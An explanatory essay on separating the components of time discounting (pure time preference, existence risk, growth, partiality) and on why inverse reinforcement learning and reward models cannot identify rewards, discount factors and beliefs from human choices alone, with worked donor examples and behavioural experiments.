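# Separating the components of time discounting in preferences learned from human choices

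## What a discount rate is made of and what a preference learner observes

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists and governments use it to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and they usually express it as a discount rate, the percentage by which the weight falls each year. Machine learning researchers also encounter discount rates when they build systems that infer people's values from their choices, because most choices have consequences that arrive at different times. The choice data yield a single rate, but people may have had several unrelated reasons for their choices, and it is not obvious that a learning system can tell those reasons apart.

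A donor can pay £100 to a household in her town today, or £500 in today's prices to a household in the same town 50 years from now. She picks the £100. She may care less about what happens later just because it is later. She may doubt that the town, or the fund holding the money, will still exist. She may expect households in 50 years to be so much richer that £500 would do less for them than £100 does now. Or she may feel closer to people she could meet in the street than to their grandchildren. Any one of these reasons, if strong enough, would lead her to pick the £100.

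Economists once kept such motives apart. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace the list back to John Rae, who in 1834 attributed the extravagance of sailors and soldiers to the uncertainty of their lives. In 1937 Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model combined all the motives into a single rate, though Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. Frederick and his co-authors want to separate the motives again. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and reserve "time preference" for wanting utility (roughly, wellbeing) sooner rather than later.

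### From four factors to one rate

Let W(t) be the weight the donor puts on one extra pound of consumption for a recipient t years ahead, relative to one extra pound for a recipient today. It is a product of four factors:

W(t) = D(t) × S(t) × M(t) × K(t)

D(t) is pure time preference, the weight left on a benefit when only its date differs. S(t) is existence uncertainty, the donor's probability that the recipient and the benefit will both be there. M(t) is the growth effect, the wellbeing that an extra pound brings at date t divided by the wellbeing it brings now. It has to describe the futures in which the recipients exist, since a disaster that might destroy the town might also leave its survivors poor. K(t) is partiality, the weight the donor gives people at date t because of their relation to her, relative to the weight she gives today's recipients.

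Suppose now that each factor shrinks at a constant rate. Pure time preference at rate δ gives D(t) = e^(−δt). A hazard rate h, the chance per year that the recipient or the benefit disappears, gives S(t) = e^(−ht). Partiality that declines at a yearly rate κ gives K(t) = e^(−κt). The growth effect takes one more step. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the utility function that most of the literature assumes, u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption. Its slope, the value of one extra pound, is c^(−η). The number η is the elasticity of marginal utility: when consumption rises by 1%, an extra pound loses about η% of its value. If consumption grows at rate g, then M(t) = e^(−ηgt). Multiplying the four factors adds their exponents, so the observed rate is

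r = δ + h + ηg + κ

With h and κ left out this is the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, around which Greaves organises the economic debate.

A single choice only puts a bound on r. By taking £100 over £500 in 50 years, the donor shows that her rate is at least 3.2% a year. If she would wait for £1,000, it is at most 4.6%. More questions of this kind narrow the range. Suppose they show that she is indifferent between £100 now and £739 in 50 years, which means a rate of 4%. Two readings of that 4% will serve as a running example. In Reading A, all of it is pure time preference. In Reading B, it is the sum of three other components: a perceived hazard of 0.5% a year, a growth effect of 2.1% (expected growth of 1.4% times an elasticity of 1.5), and a decline in her partiality of 1.4% a year.

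| Component | Yearly rate, Reading A | Yearly rate, Reading B | Weight left after 50 years, A | Weight left after 50 years, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 4.0% | 0 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Existence uncertainty (h) | 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.779 |
| Growth effect (ηg) | 0 | 2.1% | 1 | 0.350 |
| Partiality (κ) | 0 | 1.4% | 1 | 0.497 |
| All four together | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.135 | 0.135 |

In Reading B the donor thinks the recipients have a 78% chance of existing, expects them to be twice as rich as people today, and cares about them half as much. In Reading A she believes and feels none of this. But if the offers differ only in size and date, the two readings always predict the same choice.

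Official discount rates are sums of separate components. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) breaks down the 3.5% rate then in force for British public projects into three parts: 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% for growth (an elasticity of 1 times a growth rate of 2%). The risk term is a little broader than a hazard rate because HM Treasury also includes "systemic" risks, some of which would leave the beneficiaries alive. The labels also vary between documents. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* combines the 0.5% and the 1% into a "time preference" of 1.5%.

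Academic usage mixes the components too. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, surveyed 29 philosophers and 197 economists on each term of the Ramsey equation. Among those who wanted δ above zero, the most common reason in both groups was the risk that future society will not exist, which is a hazard rate. δ can also include partiality. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, defends a form of partiality he calls "discounting for kinship", on which a generation may have reasons to favour the generations more closely related to it. A published figure for "pure time preference" may therefore contain three of the four components, and needs checking before it is compared with the narrower δ in the equation above.

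Experiments have the same trouble at much shorter delays. Frederick and his co-authors criticize a study by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, in which people said how much money they would need later to match a sum due to them now. In the cover story, they had come to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was "temporarily short of funds", which could have made them doubt that they would be paid later. The participants had lived through three-digit inflation, and the instructions invited them to think about their future assets. Their answers implied rates of 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues consider it possible that doubts about payment, inflation, the option of investing the money and expected wealth fully explain these rates, leaving no pure time preference. Inflation and investment returns lie outside the four components, so a money experiment can also pick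 up influences that the equation leaves out. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a later review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, points out that experiments with earlier and later payments directly measure the rate of return people require on money, and that inferring a discount rate on wellbeing from it requires a model.

### Discount functions

The constant rates above make the total weight exponential. Under exponential discounting, a benefit t years away keeps the weight

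D(t) = γ^t

where γ, the discount factor, is the share of weight left after one year. A rate of 4% corresponds to a γ of about 0.96. Hyperbolic discounting replaces this with

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The quasi-hyperbolic function is a simpler approximation that economists like because it is easy to work with:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βγ^t for every later t

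Here β is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of everything after the present. The weight this adds to the present, beyond what a constant rate implies, is called present bias.

Much of the evidence against a constant rate comes from short delays. Frederick and colleagues report results by Richard Thaler in which people valued $15 now equally with $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years, which implies yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and excluded those with horizons of a year or less, the correlation between horizon and discount factor was almost exactly zero. The average horizons they plotted stop at around 15 years, so this is weak evidence for a constant rate over 50 years. Present bias does matter less as the horizon grows. A β of 0.7 adds about 36 percentage points to the average yearly rate over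 one year, but only 0.7 points over 50 years.

A non-exponential chooser can also change her mind without learning anything new. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of buying a gym membership, exercising, and then benefiting from the exercise, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals for every possible sequence of rewards. It is harder to say what she prefers when her preference at the time of purchase conflicts with her preference when it is time to exercise.

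All three formulas give the weight that remains after a delay. When a researcher fits one of them to choices about benefits that arrive at different times, the fitted curve describes the product W(t). A bend in the curve could therefore come from a hazard or a growth expectation that changes over time just as well as from pure time preference.

### What the learners receive

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, from observed behaviour in a sequence of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside the methods that economists developed separately for the same problem. Both fields describe the chooser as moving through states. In state s she takes an action a, collects a reward r(s,a), and lands in a new state s′ with a probability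 p(s′|s,a) that represents her beliefs about how the world works. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she expects to follow:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. Real people in the same state do not all act alike, so the model also needs a choice rule, a mapping from rewards and beliefs to behaviour that allows for error. The usual one is the softmax:

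P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum is over all available actions. When σ is close to zero, the chooser nearly always takes the best action, and when σ is very large, she picks at random. For the donor, £500 in 50 years counts as much as about £68 today. If σ is £50, the softmax probability that she takes the £100 is about 66% under both Reading A and Reading B.

An IRL algorithm takes trajectories, which record the states people were in and the actions they took, and searches for the reward function that makes those actions most probable. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. In principle the model has a place for each of the four components. Pure time preference belongs in γ. A hazard belongs in p, as the chance of moving to a state where nothing more happens. Expected growth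 also belongs in p, and the elasticity belongs in the curvature of r. Partiality belongs in the different rewards that r gives for benefits to different people. But trajectories do not include the chooser's beliefs. Researchers often assume that her p matches the true frequencies (rational expectations) and fix γ in advance.

A reward model works from simpler data. Its developers show people two outputs or outcomes, A and B, record which one each person prefers, and train a model to predict the answers. The standard formula bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

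P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the score the model learns to assign. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula is a softmax with two options. It gives the same 66% for the donor's choice when R is measured in units of £50. A reward model has no separate parameter for a discount factor, a transition belief or a hazard, so whatever made people prefer the earlier benefit becomes part of R.

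Both learners face an identification problem. A parameter is identified (or "point-identified") if only one value would fit unlimited data under the stated assumptions. Otherwise, all the values that fit equally well form an identified set. In the running example, unlimited choices between dated sums would identify the total, 4%. If no component can be negative, the identified set for the split contains every way of dividing 4 percentage points among the four components, including readings A and B.

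### Beliefs and values

Two of the components rest on beliefs about the world that can be mistaken. The hazard may be lower than the donor thinks, and growth may be slower. Pure time preference and partiality are values, so people can disagree about them without either side being wrong about a fact. Frederick and colleagues make almost the same distinction when they separate the reasons that change how much utility a future event will bring, such as uncertainty and greater wealth, from the reasons that change how much that utility counts. They admit that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. The growth effect involves both a belief and a value, because g is a forecast while η partly expresses how much someone minds inequality between richer and poorer people.

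People do disagree about the values in a discount rate. In the survey by Nesje and colleagues, the median philosopher put pure time preference at zero and the median economist put it at 0.5%, though only about half of the 29 philosophers gave numbers. Greaves reports an argument from partiality, that people may favour those close to them in time as they may favour friends and family, and the reply that this permission does not make later wellbeing less valuable. Policy advice can question both a value and a belief. In its 2026 submission to the Treasury's review, the research centre CETEx asked for a pure time preference of zero and questioned whether 2% growth is still a valid assumption.

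How a learned preference should change therefore depends on the split, whether the aim is to correct a belief or to delete a component. Suppose the donor learns that the true hazard is 0.1% a year rather than 0.5%. Under Reading B, her values now imply a rate of 3.6%, so £605 in 50 years matches £100 today. Under Reading A, the hazard never entered her choice, so she still requires £739.

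## Why choices alone do not fix rewards, discounting and beliefs

A learner cannot recover the donor's rewards, discount factor and beliefs from her choices alone, even with unlimited data, which gives it the probability of every action in every state. This is true even if she makes no systematic mistakes, her choices follow the softmax rule exactly, and the learner is given both facts. In practice, learners aren't given how rational people are, which adds a further problem.

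### From choice probabilities back to rewards

It is convenient to measure values in units of σ, so that σ drops out of the softmax. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

log P(a|s) − log P(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The learner can therefore calculate differences in long-run value from the choice probabilities. When σ is £50, the donor takes £100 now over £500 in 50 years about 66% of the time. The odds are 1.9 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.9 is about 0.65. Multiplying that by £50 gives £32, so the later offer is worth £32 less to her than the earlier one. As with a reward model's scores, her choices reveal only this difference, not the level of either value.

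The next step is to split each long-run value into what the donor gets immediately and what she expects afterwards:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The learner needs a discount factor γ and transition beliefs p to do this subtraction. It also needs to know the level of Q. Economists usually supply the level with an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward they declare to be known, typically zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows how everything else then follows. For the anchor action, the value equation and the softmax together give

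V(s) = γ Σ p(s′|s,anchor) V(s′) − log P(anchor|s)

This system has one equation and one unknown per state, and it has a single solution when γ is below 1. From V the learner gets the value of the anchor action, then the values of all the other actions, and finally their rewards. But γ and p are inputs to this calculation, and different values for them give different rewards that fit the data perfectly each time.

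The sources disagree about how much the anchor assumes. Kang calls it a normalization, not a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still fit any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards, which can mispredict behaviour once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust's point is more important for discounting. Setting the reward for "do nothing" to zero in every state is a substantial claim about what the donor values. It means that, if she does nothing, she gets the same reward from a year in which the town flourishes as from a year in which it no longer exists.

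### Every discount factor fits

John Rust stated the general non-identification result in 1994. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that to recover the remaining rewards from choices, a researcher must assume the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of people's tastes, and the rewards of one reference action. For any values the researcher picks, exactly one set of remaining rewards reproduces the observed choices, so the data cannot rule out any discount factor, even zero. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the observation that a model of someone who ignores the future can fit the choices of any forward-looking person.

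These theorems about economists' models also apply to IRL. Kang proves that the standard economic model, in which people have random tastes that the researcher can't see, gives the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL, in which the chooser gets a bonus for varying her actions.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) gives a proof that starts in the last period and works backwards. The proof allows any discount factor γ and any beliefs, and sets the reward of the reference action to zero. In the last period there is no future, so the log ratio between an action's probability and the reference action's probability equals that action's reward. These rewards determine V, the value of arriving in each state. One period earlier, the log ratio equals the action's reward plus γ times the difference in expected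 V between that action and the reference action. The learner already has γ, V and the beliefs, so it can subtract the second term to get the reward, then repeat the process for each earlier period. Each step has one equation for each unknown reward and exactly one solution, so the procedure works for any γ and cannot reveal that γ is wrong.

Here is the proof at work on a small case. This year the donor can put £100 in a fund or spend it. Next year, if the fund has survived, she can give the money to a household or take it back. She opens the fund half the time, and when it is there the following year she gives the money away 90% of the time. Spending and taking the money back are the reference actions, and if the fund has failed there is nothing left to decide and the value is zero. In the second year, the reward for giving is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The value of having the fund is V = log(e^2.20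 + e^0) = 2.30, slightly more than 2.20 because her random tastes sometimes make the other action better. In the first year the log ratio is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so

0 = r(open) + γ × q × 2.30

where q is her probability that the fund will survive the year.

Abbring and colleagues prove their theorem for a present-biased chooser who is "sophisticated", meaning that she knows she will be present-biased later as well. Her present bias adds a factor β to the same equation, so the last term becomes β × γ × q × 2.30. The table gives the reward for opening the fund under several assumptions, all of which predict exactly the same behaviour.

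| Discount factor γ | Believed survival q | Present-bias factor β | Reward for opening the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.15 |
| 0 | any | any | 0 |

In the first row, the donor finds it a serious nuisance to open the fund and cares about next year as much as this one. In the last row, she doesn't mind opening it and doesn't care about next year at all. The three middle rows have the same reward and differ only in whether impatience, doubt or present bias halves the weight of the future. Skalse and Abate show that rewards remain only partially identifiable under hyperbolic discounting too.

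### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust explain the failure by counting parameters. With |S| states and |A| actions, behaviour supplies |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The unknowns number

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

for the discount factor, the rewards (with an anchor action in each state) and the beliefs. With 3 states and 2 actions, that is 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 unknowns against 3 observed probabilities. The formula overcounts a little, since transition probabilities also have to add up to one. Only 12 of the 18 beliefs are free, which leaves 16 unknowns. More data would measure the 3 probabilities more precisely without adding a fourth. A finer description of the world makes the gap wider, because beliefs grow with the square of the number of states. For 100 states and 2 actions, the formula gives 20,101 unknowns against 100 probabilities.

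They also describe what they call a trivial estimator, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability:

r̂(s,a) = log P(a|s)

To see that r̂ fits the choices, suppose that V is zero in every state. Then Q equals r̂, which is log P, so the softmax of Q is P. V is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, consistent with the assumption. Because every future state has a value of zero, the discount factor and beliefs have no effect. In the fund example, the trivial rewards are −0.69 each for opening the fund and for spending, −0.11 for giving the money away and −2.30 for taking it back. They reproduce the donor's behaviour for every γ and every q, but they are useless as an account of her values because they only restate how often she does each thing.

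### Potential shaping

The trivial estimator is one member of a large family of rewards that all fit. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward r with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999. It adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and h assigns a number to each state. This subtracts h(s) from the long-run value of every action available in state s. The differences between those values stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too.

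The extra terms do not change the choices of someone who discounts by γ. Moving to a new state s′ adds γh(s′) to her reward, and acting from that state one period later subtracts h(s′). Discounted back one period, the amount subtracted equals the amount added, so the two cancel. Suppose γ is 0.96 and h is 10 whenever the donor's fund is open and zero otherwise. The shaped reward then adds 9.6 for opening the fund, subtracts 0.4 for each year she keeps it open, and subtracts 10 when she closes it. Someone who saw these numbers might conclude that she loves starting funds and hates ending them, but she behaves the same as she would without the extra terms. Setting h equal to the true value function V gives the trivial estimator.

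If the discount factor and the beliefs are known, shaping is the only ambiguity left. Kang states this as a theorem and attributes it to Magnac and Thesmar and to later work by Cao and colleagues. Counting parameters gives the same result. With 3 states, 2 actions and no anchor, there are 6 rewards. Behaviour fixes 3 combinations of them, and h accounts for the other 3. If γ and p are also unknown, the set of possible explanations is larger. The invariance also holds only for the γ and p in the formula. Rawat and Rust point out that r and r_h can predict different behaviour under new transition probabilities. Changing the discount factor also breaks the cancellation.

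Some IRL methods are designed to separate reward from potential. Adversarial IRL does this by building the shaping formula into a classifier trained to tell a person's behaviour from an imitator's. Kang finds that even after ideal training, the classifier contains only log P(a|s), the same information as the trivial estimator. Extracting a reward from it requires further conditions, including that rewards depend only on the state and that transitions are deterministic. The second condition fails for a donor who doubts that the recipients will survive, because a hazard is a chance transition.

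### The trade-off among the four components

The later offer's value of about £68 is the product of three factors that the learner cannot observe separately: the discount factor raised to the 50th power, the believed chance that the recipients will exist, and the reward the donor assigns to their getting £500. In Reading A these are 0.135, 1 and £500. In Reading B they are 1, 0.779 and £87, where the reward is lower because of the growth effect and partiality. A change in one factor can offset a change in another.

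The choice also fits a static reading, in which γ is zero and the donor gets an immediate reward worth £68 from the act of providing for the future, whatever happens afterwards. This reading is plausible because people do give partly for the satisfaction of giving.

Offers at other dates do not help by themselves, because if the reward can depend on when the recipients live, each new date adds another unknown. The learner has to either assume something about how rewards change with the date or find data in which future payoffs vary while current ones don't (an exclusion restriction).

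*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that applied work rarely estimates the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2019) give 0.95 as a typical fixed value in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Over long horizons, the value chosen can determine which rewards the learner infers. A γ of 0.95 leaves a weight of 0.077 after 50 years. With that weight and no hazard, the learner has to give the future household's £500 a reward of about £880 to explain the donor's choices, as if she cared more about future people than about present ones. With γ fixed at 1, the same choices imply a reward of £68, and she seems to care much less about future people than about present ones.

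### What rational expectations buys

The most powerful assumption in common use is rational expectations, under which the chooser's beliefs are correct. The learner can then estimate those beliefs by counting how often each action leads to each state. With 3 states and 2 actions, this determines all 12 free belief parameters. It leaves 4 unknowns against 3 observed probabilities, and the extra unknown is the discount factor.

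A researcher who does not assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities has to fix something else to learn those beliefs from choices. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) lets beliefs differ from the true probabilities and recovers them from choices. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) points out that this method takes the discount factor as given. Liu and Lin use the same two equations, but supply the transition probabilities and solve for the discount factor. In their example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine as its contract runs out. If the machine is in the same condition at two dates, comparing the firm's choices cancels the immediate payoff and leaves the discount factor multiplied by a change in future value. With two dates, any discount factor between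 0 and 1 fits. A third date can identify the discount factor, but only because the transition probabilities are already known and the choices change over time.

Knowing the reward can also make it possible to infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. This was possible because there is little doubt about the reward, which is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. There is no agreed reward of this kind for a donation to people in 2300.

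Rational expectations are plausible when people can watch the same events happen many times, as a bus company does when its engines wear out. Magnac and Thesmar assume "perfect expectations" but call this "quite a strong assumption", partly because it implies that people know economy-wide shocks in advance. They also say that such expectations must be based on observation. People can learn the odds by watching others in the same position, but not the consequences of actions that nobody takes.

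For events centuries away, neither the donor nor the learner has that basis. Nobody has observed enough civilizations to know how often one lasts another 300 years, so the learner has no frequencies to substitute for the donor's beliefs. People also disagree about the hazard. A donor who puts it at 0.1% a year gives the recipients an 82% chance of existing in 200 years, and one who puts it at 0.5% gives them 37%. At most one of them can have rational expectations. If the learner assumes 0.1% for both, it will attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points in the second donor's annual discount rate to impatience or indifference to future people.

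*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that researchers should ask people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming them. Asking the donor would remove one unknown. If she says that the recipients have a 78% chance of existing in 50 years, and the learner treats her answer as accurate, it can divide £68 by 0.78 to get £87. It would still have to determine how much of the drop from £500 to £87 is due to the discount factor and how much to the reward.

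## Telling a time preference from a mistake

So far the learner has had a correct model of how the donor chooses, in which she follows the softmax rule and makes no systematic mistakes. Real people forget, misjudge and act on impulse, and the learner has no description of how they do so. It has to infer both what the donor wants and how she turns her wants into choices from the same behaviour. If she passes up £500 for people in 50 years, she may not value those people much, or she may value them and choose badly.

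### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the main result on this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat the choice rule as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a full description of what the person does in every state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some choice rule p gives p(R) = π.

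To prove this, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward. A person with this choice rule would act the same way whatever she wanted, so her behaviour is no evidence of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any behaviour but are useless as explanations. Suppose the donor always opens the fund and gives the money away a year later.

| Choice rule | Reward function | What this implies about the donor |
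|---|---|---|
| Always follow π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She loves each thing she does and never looks ahead |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates each thing she does and always picks the worst option |

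The middle row closely resembles the trivial estimator, which also turns a record of behaviour into a reward. The ambiguity among the three pairs is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which a learner can reduce by watching the same person under different transition probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this need not help when the choice rule is unknown, because each of the three pairs can also fit whatever she does in a new environment.

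### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

These pairs look contrived, but the usual remedy of preferring simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives the policy π, so a program that produces the pair needs only a little more code to produce π. No compatible pair can therefore have a much shorter program than π itself. Adding a few lines to a program for π is enough to produce any of the three pairs in the table ("return π whatever the reward", for example), so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

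Preferring simpler descriptions also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the donor's choices, then so does a pair in which she wants the reverse of R and her choice rule reverses what she wants. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so a learner that prefers short programs has almost no reason to favour a donor who wants to help future people over one who wants to harm them but always chooses the opposite.

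Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic pair is much longer than the contrived ones, because a realistic account has to include the size of each bias in each situation. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account also has to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about this between cultures and even with themselves on different occasions. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic pair is a single character. The argument therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, which nobody has managed to define precisely. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the realistic pair is still only as simple as its own negative, so simplicity can't distinguish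 between them.

They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly, which they call normative assumptions. The learner can't get these from behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

### Valuing the future less or overlooking it

For discounting, the learner doesn't need anything as strange as a donor who always does the opposite of what she wants. Let w be the weight that the donor's own values give to £1 for people in 50 years, and let b be the share of that weight that influences her decision. She might have a b below 1 because distant people are hard to picture, or because she doesn't think that far ahead. When she decides, the later offer counts as

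b × w × £500

Several donors with different values can then make the same choices:

| Donor | w | b | How much the later offer counts | What it is worth by her values | Result of taking the £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values future people less, chooses well | 0.135 | 1 | £68 | £68 | Gains £32 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 0.27 | £68 | £250 | Loses £150 |
| Values future people equally, chooses short-sightedly | 1 | 0.135 | £68 | £500 | Loses £400 |

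All three therefore take the £100 equally often. Offers at other dates don't distinguish them, because b can fall with the delay exactly as w does. An adviser who mistakes the last donor for the first would help her keep making a choice that costs her £400 by her own standards. An adviser who makes the opposite mistake would push the first donor to give up £100 for something she values at £68.

### Three kinds of hyperbolic chooser

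A learner that knows the reward and discount functions still can't predict behaviour without the choice rule. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the rewards are −1, −16 and 30, and going home at any point gives zero. A woman plans to exercise, but no longer wants to once she has bought the membership. Skalse and Abate define three ways of handling this conflict.

A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive chooser makes the best plan at each moment but doesn't foresee that she will abandon it. She buys the membership and then goes home, ending up with −1. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would go home, so buying is worth −1 to her and not buying is worth zero, and she never buys.

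Suppose a learner knows these rewards but wrongly assumes exponential discounting. An exponential chooser buys the membership only if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is at least zero, which requires a γ of at least 0.59. The learner would infer a γ above 0.59 from the resolute woman's behaviour and a γ below 0.59 from the sophisticated woman's, although the two have the same discount function. No γ fits the naive woman, because buying requires at least 0.59 and going home afterwards requires at most 0.53.

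Her behaviour is therefore evidence of a mistake, as long as the learner can treat buying a membership as a definite cost. Otherwise, it can explain her behaviour just as well by inferring that she enjoys owning a membership and dislikes exercise. Skalse and Abate don't try to determine which of the three kinds of chooser most resembles real people. They also show that a reward learned under one discount function may not be enough to determine what the person should do under another.

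### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

People's choices over money look hyperbolic, and economists have usually attributed this to people's preferences, such as a special attachment to the present. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether the pattern might instead come from the difficulty of the problem, by giving people the same calculation without the delay.

In the ordinary version of their task, a participant compares a fixed payment, say $50 in 12 months, with a list of smaller payments today that go down by $2 per row. The row at which she switches shows roughly how much the later payment is worth to her. In the "atemporal mirror" of this task, the $50 shrinks 12 times, keeping 96% of its value at each step, and she receives whatever is left immediately. The correct valuation is $50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64, regardless of how patient she is, and any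 other answer can cost her money. Correct answers always imply the same yearly rate of loss, about 39%, however many steps there are.

Enke and colleagues recruited 500 people online, who each did 18 tasks of both kinds in random order. The main comparison used only the kind of task each person saw first, which left 254 people for the delay tasks and 246 for the mirror tasks. The delayed payments, up to seven years away, were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants to assume these payments carried no risk. Choices in the mirror tasks could earn real bonuses.

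The hyperbolic pattern appeared with both real delays and mirrors. With real delays, the yearly rate implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps, 86% as much. (A regression table in the 2024 version of the study gives 5.76 and 5.14, a ratio of 89%.) People undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Their answers varied too little with the number of steps, which produces a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. Every payment in the mirrors was immediate, so the correct β was 1. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror data, they got 0.85, which would normally count as clear present bias.

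People who valued a delayed payment less also tended to value its mirror less, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between problems. This is high for the field, and about as high as the correlation other researchers found when people repeated identical delay tasks months apart. It supports the idea that one source of error affects both tasks, which similar averages alone couldn't establish.

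A second group of 645 people did only delay tasks. After each list, they said how sure they were that their true valuation lay in the range their choices implied. They expressed some doubt, which Enke and colleagues call "cognitive uncertainty", in 75% of their decisions. Each person also completed two of the lists twice, and 60% of the repeated decisions were inconsistent. As the delay grew from about a month to seven years, the implied yearly rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in decisions with some doubt and by a factor of 2 in decisions with none. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was 10% as steep as in the remaining decisions.

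Enke and colleagues estimate from this last comparison that mistakes cause at least 90% of the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence than the mirrors, because people who are sure of their answers may also have different preferences, and someone who always picks the end of the list will also look consistent. But making the problem harder had the effect they expected. Another 302 people saw either the payments or the dates as formulas, such as $(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12 for $40, and had 25 seconds to answer. Their average uncertainty was 35%, compared with 22% for people who saw plain descriptions, and the hyperbolic pattern was stronger. A further 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year, and the link with doubt and inconsistency appeared there too.

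Some present bias survived these tests. Economists can also measure it by delaying both payments by the same amount and checking whether people become more patient. In the delay tasks they did, by about 4 percentage points a year, and the size of the effect was unrelated to their doubts. The equivalent change in the mirrors had the opposite effect. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend this method over estimating β from the shape of the curve, which gives a much larger estimate of the bias.

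The study is about the shape of the discount curve and doesn't show that people's average level of impatience is a mistake. In the mirrors, the experimenters set the rate at which payments shrank to 0.96, to match the monthly discount factor they had estimated from the delay tasks. In the delay tasks, each person used her own rate. Enke and colleagues say that there are "at best weak reasons" to expect similar patience in the two. If the donor requires 4% a year, she can't learn from the mirrors whether she should require 4% or zero. The participants were also valuing money for themselves within seven years, so the study doesn't show whether people make the same errors about strangers in 50 years.

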